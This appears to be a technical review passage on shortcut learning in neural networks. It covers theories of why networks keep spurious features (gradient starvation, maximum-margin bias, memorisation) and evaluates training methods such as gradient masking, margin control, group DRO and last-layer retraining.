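The last phase takes up most of training. The majority examples now have large margins and small errors, so the shortcut grows more slowly. As the margins increase, they also exponentially slow the growth of the exclusive-or signal. This is gradient starvation in a network that can learn new features, whereas the earlier theorem relied on a linear approximation.

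LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of exceptions, λ, is much smaller than 1/log d, where d is the input length, then accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the exceptions as d increases. The result holds at about the time when the same network would have learned the exclusive-or if there were no shortcut. The proof does not cover much longer training, and it requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer.

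The reason for this condition is familiar from the sky example. In the last phase, the shortcut weight grows in proportion to

1 − λ − p

where p is the probability that the network typically gives to the correct label of a majority example. Growth stops when p reaches 1 − λ, just as the weight on sky settled when the forecast reached 70%. If exceptions are rare enough, the network does not reach this point in the time that the theorem covers. If they make up a constant share, it does reach it and may overshoot. The shortcut weight then shrinks, which leaves more gradient for the exclusive-or.

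Simulations with d = 100 and ten hidden units support this explanation. When exceptions were common enough, the shortcut weight rose and then fell, and several units began responding to the exclusive-or signal after about 500 steps. The network still retained the shortcut, with some units responding mainly to it and others mainly to the exclusive-or. As exceptions became more common, a larger share of the network responded mainly to the exclusive-or. In similar simulations with 50 hidden units, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly when exceptions were common enough.

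LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary and have no proof for the full network. For a single idealised unit, they estimate how long the core signal takes to overtake a shortcut that has already settled:

time = log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ)

Here w₀ is the initial size of the core signal, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) also appears in the table on gradient starvation, where 5% exceptions left a pull of 95 from 1,000 pictures. If w₀ is 0.01, the core signal takes about 13 units of time when 10% of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1% are, and 404 when 0.1% are. A small share of exceptions can therefore teach a network the core feature, but only if training lasts long enough and the exceptions keep producing errors.

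### Kernel eigenfunctions and game theory

Two other accounts from 2026 agree that networks learn shortcuts early, but disagree about what determines the final result. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, break a network's output down into the eigenfunctions of its neural tangent kernel. These are patterns over the inputs that a wide network learns independently of one another when it trains on squared error. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, and the remaining error in a pattern falls as

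e^(−η × eigenvalue × time)

Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network on data that form clusters, such as planes with sky, birds without sky and the smaller groups of exceptions. Larger clusters produce patterns with larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also calculate how much weight each pattern has after training. If the cluster centres all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, a cluster that contains a share π of the data receives a weight of size

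π / (v + π)

where v is the average variance within the clusters. The corresponding eigenvalue is v + π.

If one cluster has 45% of the examples, another has 5%, and the variance v within each cluster is 0.01, the network learns the larger cluster's pattern 7.7 times as fast but ends up giving it only 1.2 times as much weight. If v is 0.5, it learns that pattern only 1.7 times as fast but gives it 5.2 times as much weight. The network can eventually fit small clusters almost as well as large ones when the clusters are tight. But when they are spread out, a large weight on a rare pattern adds error to every other example, so even the best linear solution favours the majority. Lim and colleagues therefore question Hermann and colleagues' assumption, in their kernel argument, that this variance is very small.

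Lim and colleagues also show that the imbalance can persist under a penalty that keeps margins small, so a tendency to maximise margins cannot be its only cause. To check their explanation on a deeper network, they trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and measured how well different labels matched the kernel's leading patterns. Labels based on the shortcut matched better than the true labels. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this test does not show that the kernel can be used to identify an unknown shortcut in advance.

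*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* instead treats the training examples as players in a game. Each example can push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. The more successful choice spreads, although examples occasionally switch at random. The paper proves that in the long run all examples push towards the shortcut if each training step uses the whole training set, and towards the core feature if each step uses a small random batch. A few examples that favour the core feature have little influence on an average over the whole set, but they may make up a large part of one batch.

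These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The network must already contain separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, each example has only two possible strategies, and the rules for how strategies spread model gradient descent but are not derived from it. The paper also acknowledges that recovery may be difficult if a network learns too much of the shortcut early on.

Its experiments use a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label 90% of the time. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, as the theory predicts. On ordinary test pictures, accuracy was 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% with the full training set as one batch. The accuracy difference is weaker evidence than the change in bias, because colour still helps predict the label on ordinary test pictures.

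Noise in the inputs has a similar effect in both accounts. In Lim and colleagues' analysis, more variation within clusters gives the majority's features more influence after training. In the game-theory experiments, adding random noise to the pictures increased the shortcut bias. Lim and colleagues' final weights are the best linear solution for the data, so any training procedure that reaches it gives the same result, whatever the batch size, but in the game-theory account, batch size can determine which feature dominates.

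The exclusive-or theorem can be consistent with the game-theory account, even though the shortcut wins in the theorem's model with a random batch at every step. The proof requires very large batches, whose gradients are close to the average over all the data, and the simulations used batches of 5,000. In that model, the result depends on how common the exceptions are and how long training lasts. The effect of small batches is untested.

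## Why a disputed feature survives when another settles every label

A network that first learns a shortcut, such as the sky, may keep relying on it after long training, even when a core feature, such as feathers, determines every label. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on data in which the core feature is always right and the shortcut adds no further information. After 50,000 passes through the training set, the classifier still relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

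### A shortcut that adds nothing

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input of d numbers:

x = (B × z, y, δ)

The first number is the shortcut. Its sign, z, matches the label with probability ρ, and the factor B makes it large. The second number is the core feature, which here is the label itself. The other d − 2 numbers, δ, are random draws from a bell curve, unrelated to the label. In a photograph, they would be details such as the exact outline of a cloud, which make the picture unique but don't indicate its class.

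Puli and colleagues set d to 300 and B to 10, and trained a classifier with log loss on 1,000 examples. The shortcut was right in 90% of these examples but in only 10% of the 1,000 test examples. A classifier that used only the second number would make no mistakes on either set. The trained classifier made no mistakes on the training set, and its loss there fell to about 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled. Its test accuracy was below 40%, which is worse than guessing.

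Its test accuracy was about 90% on majority examples and about 30% on minority examples. Any classifier that relied more on the core feature than on the shortcut would score at least 50% on both groups. Because the noise follows a bell curve, we can use the two accuracies to calculate how much each feature contributed to the score. If the noise typically shifts the score by 1, the two features' contributions must add up to about 1.28 to produce 90% accuracy on majority examples. The core feature's contribution minus the shortcut's must be about −0.52 to produce 30% on minority examples. The shortcut therefore contributes 0.90 and the core feature 0.38, so noise influenced the scores of new examples at least as much as the shortcut did.

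A network with a hidden layer of 200 units behaved similarly. Trained on 3,000 examples of 100 numbers each, it fitted all of them but still scored below 40% on the test set after 40,000 passes. Weight decay helped only a little. In a version with 800 numbers per example, one weight decay setting raised test accuracy to about 50%, but stronger decay lowered it again. Puli and colleagues offer the explanation that weight decay penalises large weights, and a feature ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight.

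### Maximum margins

Simplicity bias cannot explain this result, because both features are linear. Puli and colleagues also point out that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early in training and doesn't explain why they fail to learn a better feature later. The theorem on gradient starvation does not apply either, because it assumes that different examples have almost nothing in common, and here most examples in a class share the same large shortcut value.

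Their own explanation starts from what happens after a classifier has fitted every training example. Doubling all the weights then doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights never stop growing. Their proportions do settle, however. Log loss shrinks exponentially as a margin grows, so the examples with the smallest margins soon produce nearly all of the gradient, and training works mainly on those. Earlier work had proved that the proportions tend towards those of the maximum-margin classifier, which solves

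minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d², subject to y_i (w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i

It gives every training example a margin of at least 1 using the smallest possible weights. Nothing in this rule favours features that are always right.

Suppose there are 90 majority examples and 10 exceptions, each with 1,000 noise values, and the shortcut is again ten times as large as the core feature. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Using the shortcut alone requires a weight of only 0.1, which reduces the sum to 0.01 and gives each majority example a margin of 1. Each exception then has a margin of −1, so the other weights must add 2 to bring it up to 1.

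The noise can raise the margins of the exceptions. If the classifier's noise weights are a small multiple of one exception's noise values, all 1,000 products of weight and noise value are positive for that exception, and they add up. For any other example, the products are positive about as often as negative, so they nearly cancel. Raising one exception's margin by 2 in this way adds about 2²/1,000 = 0.004 to the squared norm of the weights. Doing so for all ten adds 0.04, bringing the total to 0.05, a twentieth of what using the core feature requires.

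| Example | Contribution of shortcut | Contribution of noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, training | 1 | about 0 | 1 |
| Exception, training | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Majority, new | 1 | about 0 | 1 |
| Exception, new | −1 | about 0 | −1 |

The theorem that Puli and colleagues prove makes this comparison general. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of exceptions, w_z the weight on the shortcut and w_y the weight on the core feature. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that if

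n > N₀, k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k)

then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the maximum-margin classifier has

B w_z > w_y

The shortcut then contributes more to the score than the core feature. The conditions are that exceptions are rare, the noise has many dimensions for each exception, and the shortcut is large. The proof gives a lower limit on the squared weights of any classifier that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut, then uses the shortcut and the exceptions' noise to construct a classifier with smaller squared weights. This construction works because an exception's margin grows in proportion to d, while the accidental effect on other examples grows only in proportion to √d.

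The theorem does not cover the experiment. The proof sets C₁ to about 5.6 million, so with 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples the input would need more than four billion dimensions. Such constants are often far larger than necessary, but the rough calculation above also fails to predict the result. With about 100 exceptions and 298 noise values, using the shortcut and noise would require squared weights totaling 0.01 + 4 × 100/298 = 1.35, more than the 1 required by the core feature. Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution very slowly, and the classifier may still have been far from it after 50,000 passes. The theorem shows that a preference for large margins can be enough to preserve a useless shortcut, but not that this preference was the whole cause in the experiment.

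### Memorised exceptions

This changes what we should expect if training replaces a disputed feature with one that tells the examples apart. The classifier separated the exceptions from the majority and fit every label, but it did so using accidental details, each peculiar to one training example. A network could likewise learn that the picture with a certain cloud in the corner shows a bird, without learning anything about feathers. It would then label the next bird a plane because that picture has a different cloud.

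Once the network has memorised an exception, that example no longer pushes it towards the core feature. So the network can learn about feathers from an exception only if that is easier than learning about the cloud.

A classifier that uses only the core feature gives every example in this dataset the same margin, while one that uses the shortcut tends to give the majority larger margins during training. Puli and colleagues use this difference to design losses that even out margins.

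### Larger models and minority groups

If memorisation preserves shortcuts, models with more capacity to memorise should do worse on minority groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* by training models of increasing size on CelebA and Waterbirds. For CelebA they used a ten-layer ResNet and made its layers up to 96 times as wide. For Waterbirds they fed each picture through a fixed, pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They gave examples from small groups more weight in the loss so that all groups counted equally.

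Average test error fell as the models grew, but the error on the worst group rose:

| | Best worst-group error of a small model | Worst-group error of models that fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

The best small models still made mistakes on their training sets, with errors of 12.4% and 17.7% on the worst group. They were too small to memorise the exceptions, and the extra weight made mistakes on those examples add more to the loss, so they could lower it only by learning patterns that worked for every group. Large models could fit the exceptions one by one. The extra weight then had little effect, because the maximum-margin solution depends only on which examples the classifier must fit, not on their weights.

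Limited capacity was not enough by itself. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without the extra weight, the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds at every model size. A small model that cannot memorise a few exceptions can also misclassify them, since this raises its average loss only slightly.

Simulations show more directly that the shortcut was responsible. Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples, each with 100 noisy copies of a core feature and 100 much clearer copies of a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the shortcut with pure noise, or made the majority and minority groups equal in size, the largest models did best on the worst group.

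Their explanation is that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In the simulation, the average of the 100 core values has the right sign for only about 84% of the 3,000 examples, so a model that relied on it would have to memorise about 480, compared with only the 300 exceptions for a model that relied on the shortcut.

This cannot be the full rule, since the core feature in the data of Puli and colleagues requires no memorisation. The total size of the weights would explain both cases, because memorising an example increases it and so does relying on a feature with small values. Sagawa and colleagues had already noted that training might also neglect an accurate core feature because using it takes large weights.

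These experiments used small networks and fixed features, so they are a poor guide to how model size affects minority groups in today's much larger pretrained models.

### Where a network stores its exceptions

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised exceptions inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They tested channels, each of which detects one pattern across the whole picture. For each group of training pictures, they found the channels whose weights had the largest gradients, set one, two or three of them to zero, and measured how the group's training accuracy changed. They repeated the test with the channels with the largest weights.

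Removing up to three channels, selected by gradient, changed accuracy by at most 2.15 percentage points on the majority groups, but by up to 11.96 points on the minority groups. On CelebA, removing a single channel changed training accuracy by 10.24 points on the minority group and by no more than 4.85 points on any other group. The channels were spread over several layers, including early ones.

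A drop in accuracy when the network is damaged doesn't prove that it memorised the examples. Birds on the wrong background may lie closer to the boundary between the classes, where any damage changes their classification. If so, new pictures of the same kind should be equally sensitive. You et al. compared training pictures with new ones, and the table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after they removed the channels with the largest weights.

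| Channels removed | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.57 | 1.25 | 4.90 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 7.15 | 0.31 | 3.07 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 10.72 | 0.31 | 1.63 | 2.17 |

For waterbirds on land, the channels mattered much more for pictures the network had trained on, as we would expect if it had memorised them. But the training set has only 56 such pictures, so 10.72 points amounts to six of them. For landbirds on water, the difference shrank as more channels were removed, and it reversed when three were gone.

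The network had also memorised relatively little. You and colleagues kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out pictures, and its training accuracy was 47.83% on landbirds on water and 69.64% on waterbirds on land. Test accuracy was 12 to 13 points lower on both. Memorisation can account for that gap, but most of the error on these minority groups was already present in training. The study therefore supports the idea that a few channels can hold much of what a network has memorised, but it doesn't show what happens in a network that has fitted every exception.

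### Two results on linear models

The result of Puli and colleagues seems to contradict the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear models are nearly unbiased, even when the shortcut is many times as large as the core feature. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Hermann and colleagues | Puli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often the core feature is right | 90% | 100% |
| Can a linear model fit every label? | No | Yes |
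| Numbers in each input | 100 | 300 |
| Noise dimensions | None | 298 |
| Training examples | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Loss | Squared error | Log loss |
| Passes through the data | 100 | Up to 50,000 |

Each input in Hermann and colleagues' data contains 100 numbers, all combinations of two features, the shortcut and the core feature. Training a linear model on these inputs therefore only sets how much each feature contributes to the output. Because the classes overlap, no pair of contributions fits every label, and a single pair gives the lowest loss. A smaller weight can compensate for a larger shortcut, so the shortcut's size doesn't affect the contributions at the end of training.

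In the other dataset, many combinations of weights fit every label, and the loss can approach zero along any of them. The size of the weights then helps determine which combination training favours, and this benefits the larger feature.

Separable classes alone would not produce the bias. Without noise, the maximum-margin classifier must satisfy

w_y + B w_z ≥ 1 for the majority, and w_y − B w_z ≥ 1 for the exceptions

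Adding the two conditions shows that w_y must be at least 1, and the solution with the smallest weights is w_y = 1 and w_z = 0. The classifier therefore ignores the shortcut, however large it is. Puli and colleagues note that earlier work that left out noise concluded that ordinary training learns only the core feature.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained linear models on the same task with and without noise. The core feature determined the label, and the shortcut was five times as large and right 90% of the time. In both cases the model learned the shortcut first. Without noise, it then shifted to the core feature and classified new exceptions to the shortcut correctly, but with noise it memorised the exceptions and kept the shortcut.

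Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this for very large training sets and very weak weight decay. Without noise, accuracy on new examples tends to 100%. With enough noise dimensions and a large enough shortcut, the model's predictions on new examples tend toward always following the shortcut. Training accuracy is perfect in both cases. Their comparison changes only the noise, so it is better evidence than the contrast between the two earlier studies, which also differ in loss and training length.

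Noise can also remove the other difference between those studies, because classes that overlap along the core feature become separable once each example has enough noise dimensions of its own. This is how the large models of Sagawa and colleagues fitted every label despite a noisy core feature. The nearly unbiased result therefore depends on examples lacking unique details that a model could use to memorise their labels, which is rarely true of photographs.

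The number of examples matters for the same reason. If Puli and colleagues' classifier had 10,000 training examples instead of 1,000, it would have to memorise about 1,000 exceptions with the same 298 noise values. The rough calculation above then gives at least 13 for memorising them, compared with 1 for using the core feature. More data can therefore make a linear model give up the shortcut, even if the share of exceptions stays at 10%. A network with hidden layers can build many more features from the same input, so it may need far more examples before it gives up the shortcut.

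## Changing training so that it ignores disputed features

To stop networks from relying on shortcuts, researchers have not only added data but also changed how training combines gradients, which loss it minimises, how much it weights each example and which layers it updates. Some of these methods require the group of every training example, some require data from several sources, and a few require only the labels. Most of their published results are accuracies, so we have to infer their effect on calibration from what each method minimises.

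### Requiring gradients to agree

When training averages gradients, a large group can outvote a small one. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, proposed the AND-mask, which updates a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in most environments. An environment is a part of the training data with its own conditions, such as the pictures from one airport. With d environments and a threshold τ between 0 and 1, weight j receives an update only if

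|Σ_e sign(g_ej)| ≥ τd

where g_ej is the gradient for weight j in environment e. The update itself is the usual average gradient.

With ten environments and a threshold of 0.8, the AND-mask updates a weight only if the signs of its gradients add up to at least 8 in either direction. A nine-to-one split gives 8 and passes, but an eight-to-two split gives only 6 and fails. Suppose planes make up 70% of the sky pictures at eight airports but only 30% at two bird reserves. If the network gives sky pictures a 50% chance of showing a plane, the eight airports pull the sky weight up by 0.2 and the two reserves pull it down by 0.2. Ordinary training follows the average, 0.12 upwards, but the AND-mask leaves the weight unchanged. Feathers indicate birds in all ten places, so the network still learns to use them.

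If all ten places had the same 70/30 mix, each would push the sky weight up, so the mask would allow the update. Disagreement within an environment doesn't affect the mask, so the result depends on how the user divides the data.

One option is to treat each picture as its own environment. In the one-weight model, a batch of ten random sky pictures then passes the 0.8 threshold about 15% of the time, almost always because nine or ten of them show planes. The updates from those batches balance at a forecast of about 92%, rather than 70%. In a batch of 80, at least 72 pictures would have to agree. That almost never happens, so the forecast would stay near 50%. The mask can thus make the forecast too high or too low, depending on the batch size. Parascandolo and colleagues report accuracy and loss, but not calibration.

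They first tested the mask on artificial data in which two interlocking spirals determined the label in every environment. Each example also had shortcut values that were much easier to use but worked differently in each environment and were random in the test data. The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy in a comparison with standard regularisers and two other methods that use environment labels. It worked most reliably with a penalty on the size of the weights. The mask can stop a shortcut's weight from growing, but it does not shrink one that starts large.

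One experiment on CIFAR-10 treated each picture as its own environment. An ordinary ResNet memorised randomly assigned labels, but even a slightly raised mask threshold quickly prevented this. With the original labels, both versions learned and did well on new pictures. When a quarter of the labels were random, the masked network mostly predicted the true classes of the mislabelled pictures. Its test accuracy kept improving slowly, while the ordinary network's peaked early and then fell.

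The last test used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. A network learned to imitate a skilled artificial player from 1,000 game states in each of 64 levels. Each level counted as one environment. When the ten best runs of each method were compared, the masked version had a lower loss on new levels. Parascandolo and colleagues still doubt that the AND-mask is practical for every application.

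*SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) points out that the mask can stop training. If all ten environments must agree, only 2 of the 1,024 combinations of gradient signs allow an update. The paper calls regions where a weight receives no updates "dead zones". In its tests on the spirals, the mask's success depended heavily on the initial weights and on momentum, which keeps a weight moving in the direction of earlier updates. Noise also hurt the mask, because it can flip the sign of a tiny gradient, which counts as much as a large one.

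Their alternative, the SAND-mask, multiplies each update by

max(0, tanh((|average sign| − τ) / σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the gradients across environments divided by the square of their average. If all ten signs agree and τ is 0.8, the multiplier is close to 1 when the gradients have similar sizes, but only 0.20 when σ² is 1. There is still no update when agreement is below τ. Shahtalebi and colleagues argue that a user can choose a lower threshold because the formula also checks the sizes.

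They compared the methods on the spirals and on DomainBed, a collection of seven datasets that test networks on a kind of data absent from training, such as sketches instead of photographs. Each cell of the table gives two accuracies, the first with settings chosen on the training environments and the second with settings chosen on the test environment.

| | DomainBed average | Colored MNIST (part of DomainBed) | Spirals |
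|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% / 68.7% | 51.5% / 57.8% | 45.8% / 94.2% |
| AND-mask | 65.5% / 67.5% | 51.3% / 58.6% | 88.0% / 97.3% |
| SAND-mask | 64.6% / 67.2% | 51.8% / 62.3% | 49.2% / 91.1% |

Both masks do worse than ordinary training on average, and the SAND-mask loses most of the AND-mask's advantage on the spirals. Ordinary training also solves the spirals fairly well if the settings are chosen using the test environment. Shahtalebi and colleagues also note that a mask does not change the loss, so training still pushes the network towards the shortcut as long as using it would reduce the loss. They did not report calibration either.

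### Controlling margins

Log loss rewards ever larger margins, and the maximum-margin solution can retain a useless shortcut. Puli and colleagues therefore designed four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. These need neither groups nor environments. One of them, which earlier work on gradient starvation had proposed for a different reason, adds a penalty on the logit z:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + λz²

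where m is the margin. With λ = 0.1, the loss on an example is lowest at a margin of 1.18 and rises beyond it. Once the majority examples reach this point, a larger sky weight raises their loss as well as that of the exceptions. Training then does better with a feature that gives both groups the same margin.

In the linear task from the previous section, only a classifier that relies on the core feature alone has equal margins. For any other weights to give equal margins, the contributions from the shortcut and the noise would have to cancel on every example. Random noise makes this impossible when there are more examples than weights. Large networks have more weights than examples, so many solutions have equal margins, and equal margins no longer guarantee that the network relies only on the core feature.

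In that task, the new losses raised test accuracy to nearly 100%, compared with less than 40% for ordinary training. Puli and colleagues then tested the losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the range across the four losses.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
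|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, groups known for tuning | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin control, groups known for tuning | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Ordinary, groups unknown | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Margin control, groups unknown | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

The improvement is consistent, although each figure averages only two runs and many minority examples are still misclassified. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training also varied by more than 20 points with the step size and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large step size and high weight decay also keep margins from growing.

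They did not report calibration, but the formula implies that the probabilities will be underconfident. With λ = 0.1, a model that uses a perfect core feature assigns 76% probability to answers that are always right. A model with only the sky as evidence predicts 61% instead of 70%, so the penalty reduces the sky's influence without removing it. Equal margins are also the wrong goal when some pictures are clearer than others, because a blurred bird should get a less confident forecast than a sharp one. The argument for margin control applies to tasks in which the core feature determines every label.

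### Reweighting groups and early mistakes

If the group of every training example is known, training can focus on the group with the highest loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises

max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Sagawa and colleagues found that this was not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss near zero in every group and leaves almost no loss to reduce. They had to prevent this perfect fit by using much stronger weight decay or ending training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

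| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Strong weight decay and early stopping made ordinarily trained networks do worse on minority examples, because a network that cannot fit every example fails first on the rare ones. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

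Group DRO can also discard useful evidence. In the earlier example with a curved outline, the ideal forecasts for sky pictures are 37% plane with the outline and 90% without it. Their average loss is 0.447, but their loss on birds in the sky is 0.83. Group DRO's objective is lowest when the model ignores the sky and forecasts 20% with the outline and 80% without it, which gives every group a loss of 0.500. These forecasts are calibrated over the whole set of 2,000 pictures, but for sky pictures they are 17 and 10 points too low. Those errors may be acceptable if sky could mean something else in the new setting, but if it won't, the model loses information without any benefit.

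In practice, networks may not reach this optimum. In one artificial task in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a network misclassified nearly all minority examples before correction, and group DRO fixed only about half of these errors. Part of group DRO's advantage on benchmarks may also have little to do with features. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) got results competitive with group DRO by rescaling an ordinary network's class scores after training, which leaves its features unchanged.

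Labelling every example's group is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a network's early mistakes as a substitute. They train a first network briefly, collect the training examples it misclassifies, and train a second network on the full set with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times. Across two image and two text datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

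The method assumes that the first network has learned the shortcut but not yet the exceptions. The evidence on early training supports this, but the method depends on when that network stops training. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) notes that the network misclassifies almost every example if it stops too early and almost none if it stops too late. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point using a small validation set with group labels. When Puli and colleagues tuned the method without group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 53.3% on CelebA and 53.4% on CivilComments, lower than that of ordinary training on both.

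Networks also learn mislabelled examples late, so the second network may be trained on wrong labels many times. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that methods that rely on losses or errors can become much less accurate when labels are noisy.

Repeating the misclassified examples also distorts probabilities. In the one-weight model, the first stage gets all 300 birds wrong. If the second stage counts each of them five times, the best forecast for sky becomes 700/(700 + 1,500), or 32% plane. The sky still affects the prediction, but in the wrong direction. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, not calibration.

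### Retraining the last layer

Each of these methods changes how the whole network learns. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that this is often unnecessary. The method is to train a network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer to a small held-out set with the same number of examples from each group. This amounts to logistic regression on features the network has already learned.

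Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds show why retraining the last layer can work. A ResNet-50 trained on the usual data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. This was close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The same change raised the accuracy of a network trained without any birds on the wrong background from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could recognise the birds well but also relied on the background. The researchers found that the logits were roughly the sum of one part from the bird and one from the background, so a new last layer can reduce the background part and keep the bird part.

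The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also used stacked pictures, with a 0 or a 1 on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the two halves always matched in training, the network scored 0% on mismatched pairs. Logistic regression on its internal state could still accurately identify the lower picture when it was another digit or a garment, but not when it was a car or truck. When 1% of the training pairs were mismatched, the regression could identify all three kinds well. This qualifies the earlier finding that networks ignore complex features, since they may learn such features without using them.

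The first stage can also be changed to learn better features. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) studied an optimiser that first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This slows the learning of features that the network has already learned well and gives the examples more equal influence. With this optimiser, a linear probe's error on Waterbirds fell from 21.8% to 19.7% for the background and from 11.7% to 7.8% for the birds. The optimiser therefore improves the shortcut feature along with the core feature, and the last layer's weights determine how much the predictions rely on each.

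Later experiments had suggested that retraining might help even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, suspected that the features of training examples collapse to a single point per class during training, while those of held-out examples stay spread out, so a maximum-margin classifier could separate the groups in the held-out data. They found no such collapse, even after more than three times the usual training. The retrained layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

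They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both sets. Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. The results closely tracked those of ordinary networks trained with the same balance. Methods that seem to work without group labels often balance the groups indirectly. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, for example, weights each held-out example in proportion to

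e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example at 10% counts about 25 times as much as one at 90%, so minority examples gain influence.

The success of weighting may seem to conflict with the earlier result that weights have little effect once a model fits every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, explain that a last layer usually has fewer weights than examples and cannot fit them all. They calculate the best weight for a rare class under squared error, when each class follows a bell curve:

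r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

Here π is the rare class's share of the data, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of weights per example. If the rare class makes up 20% of 2,560 examples and the layer has 512 weights, r is 4 and δ is 0.2, so each rare example should count 7 times rather than the 4 times that would balance the classes. With the same class shares, if δ is 0.4 or more, no reweighting of the examples makes the model equally accurate on both classes.

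None of these studies of last-layer retraining reports calibration. A layer fitted to balanced groups will tend to give an unclear picture with sky in it a 50% probability of being a plane, as group DRO does. But the network can still detect the sky, since retraining only reduces the weight on it. If sky helps predict the label where the model will be used, a user can refit the last layer on a sample with realistic frequencies and bring the forecast back towards 70%.

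### Recent methods without group labels

Several newer methods try to find minority examples without any group labels, even for tuning. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for memorised exceptions after training, so it doesn't need to choose a stopping point. By then the loss no longer separates the groups, but a fixed change to the input alters the network's predictions on exceptions far more often than on majority examples. Rebalancing the data with the examples it found raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The network's predictions on mislabelled images it has memorised would probably also be sensitive to this change.

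Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, retrain the last layer on equal numbers of held-out examples with the highest and lowest losses in each class. They choose the settings by dividing other held-out data into artificial environments according to the first network's predictions. Group labels can be a disadvantage if they cover only some of the shortcuts. In a dataset with two shortcuts but labels for only one, methods that relied less on those labels coped better with both shortcuts together. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports results competitive with the best methods on most benchmarks, but examines calibration only as a secondary check.

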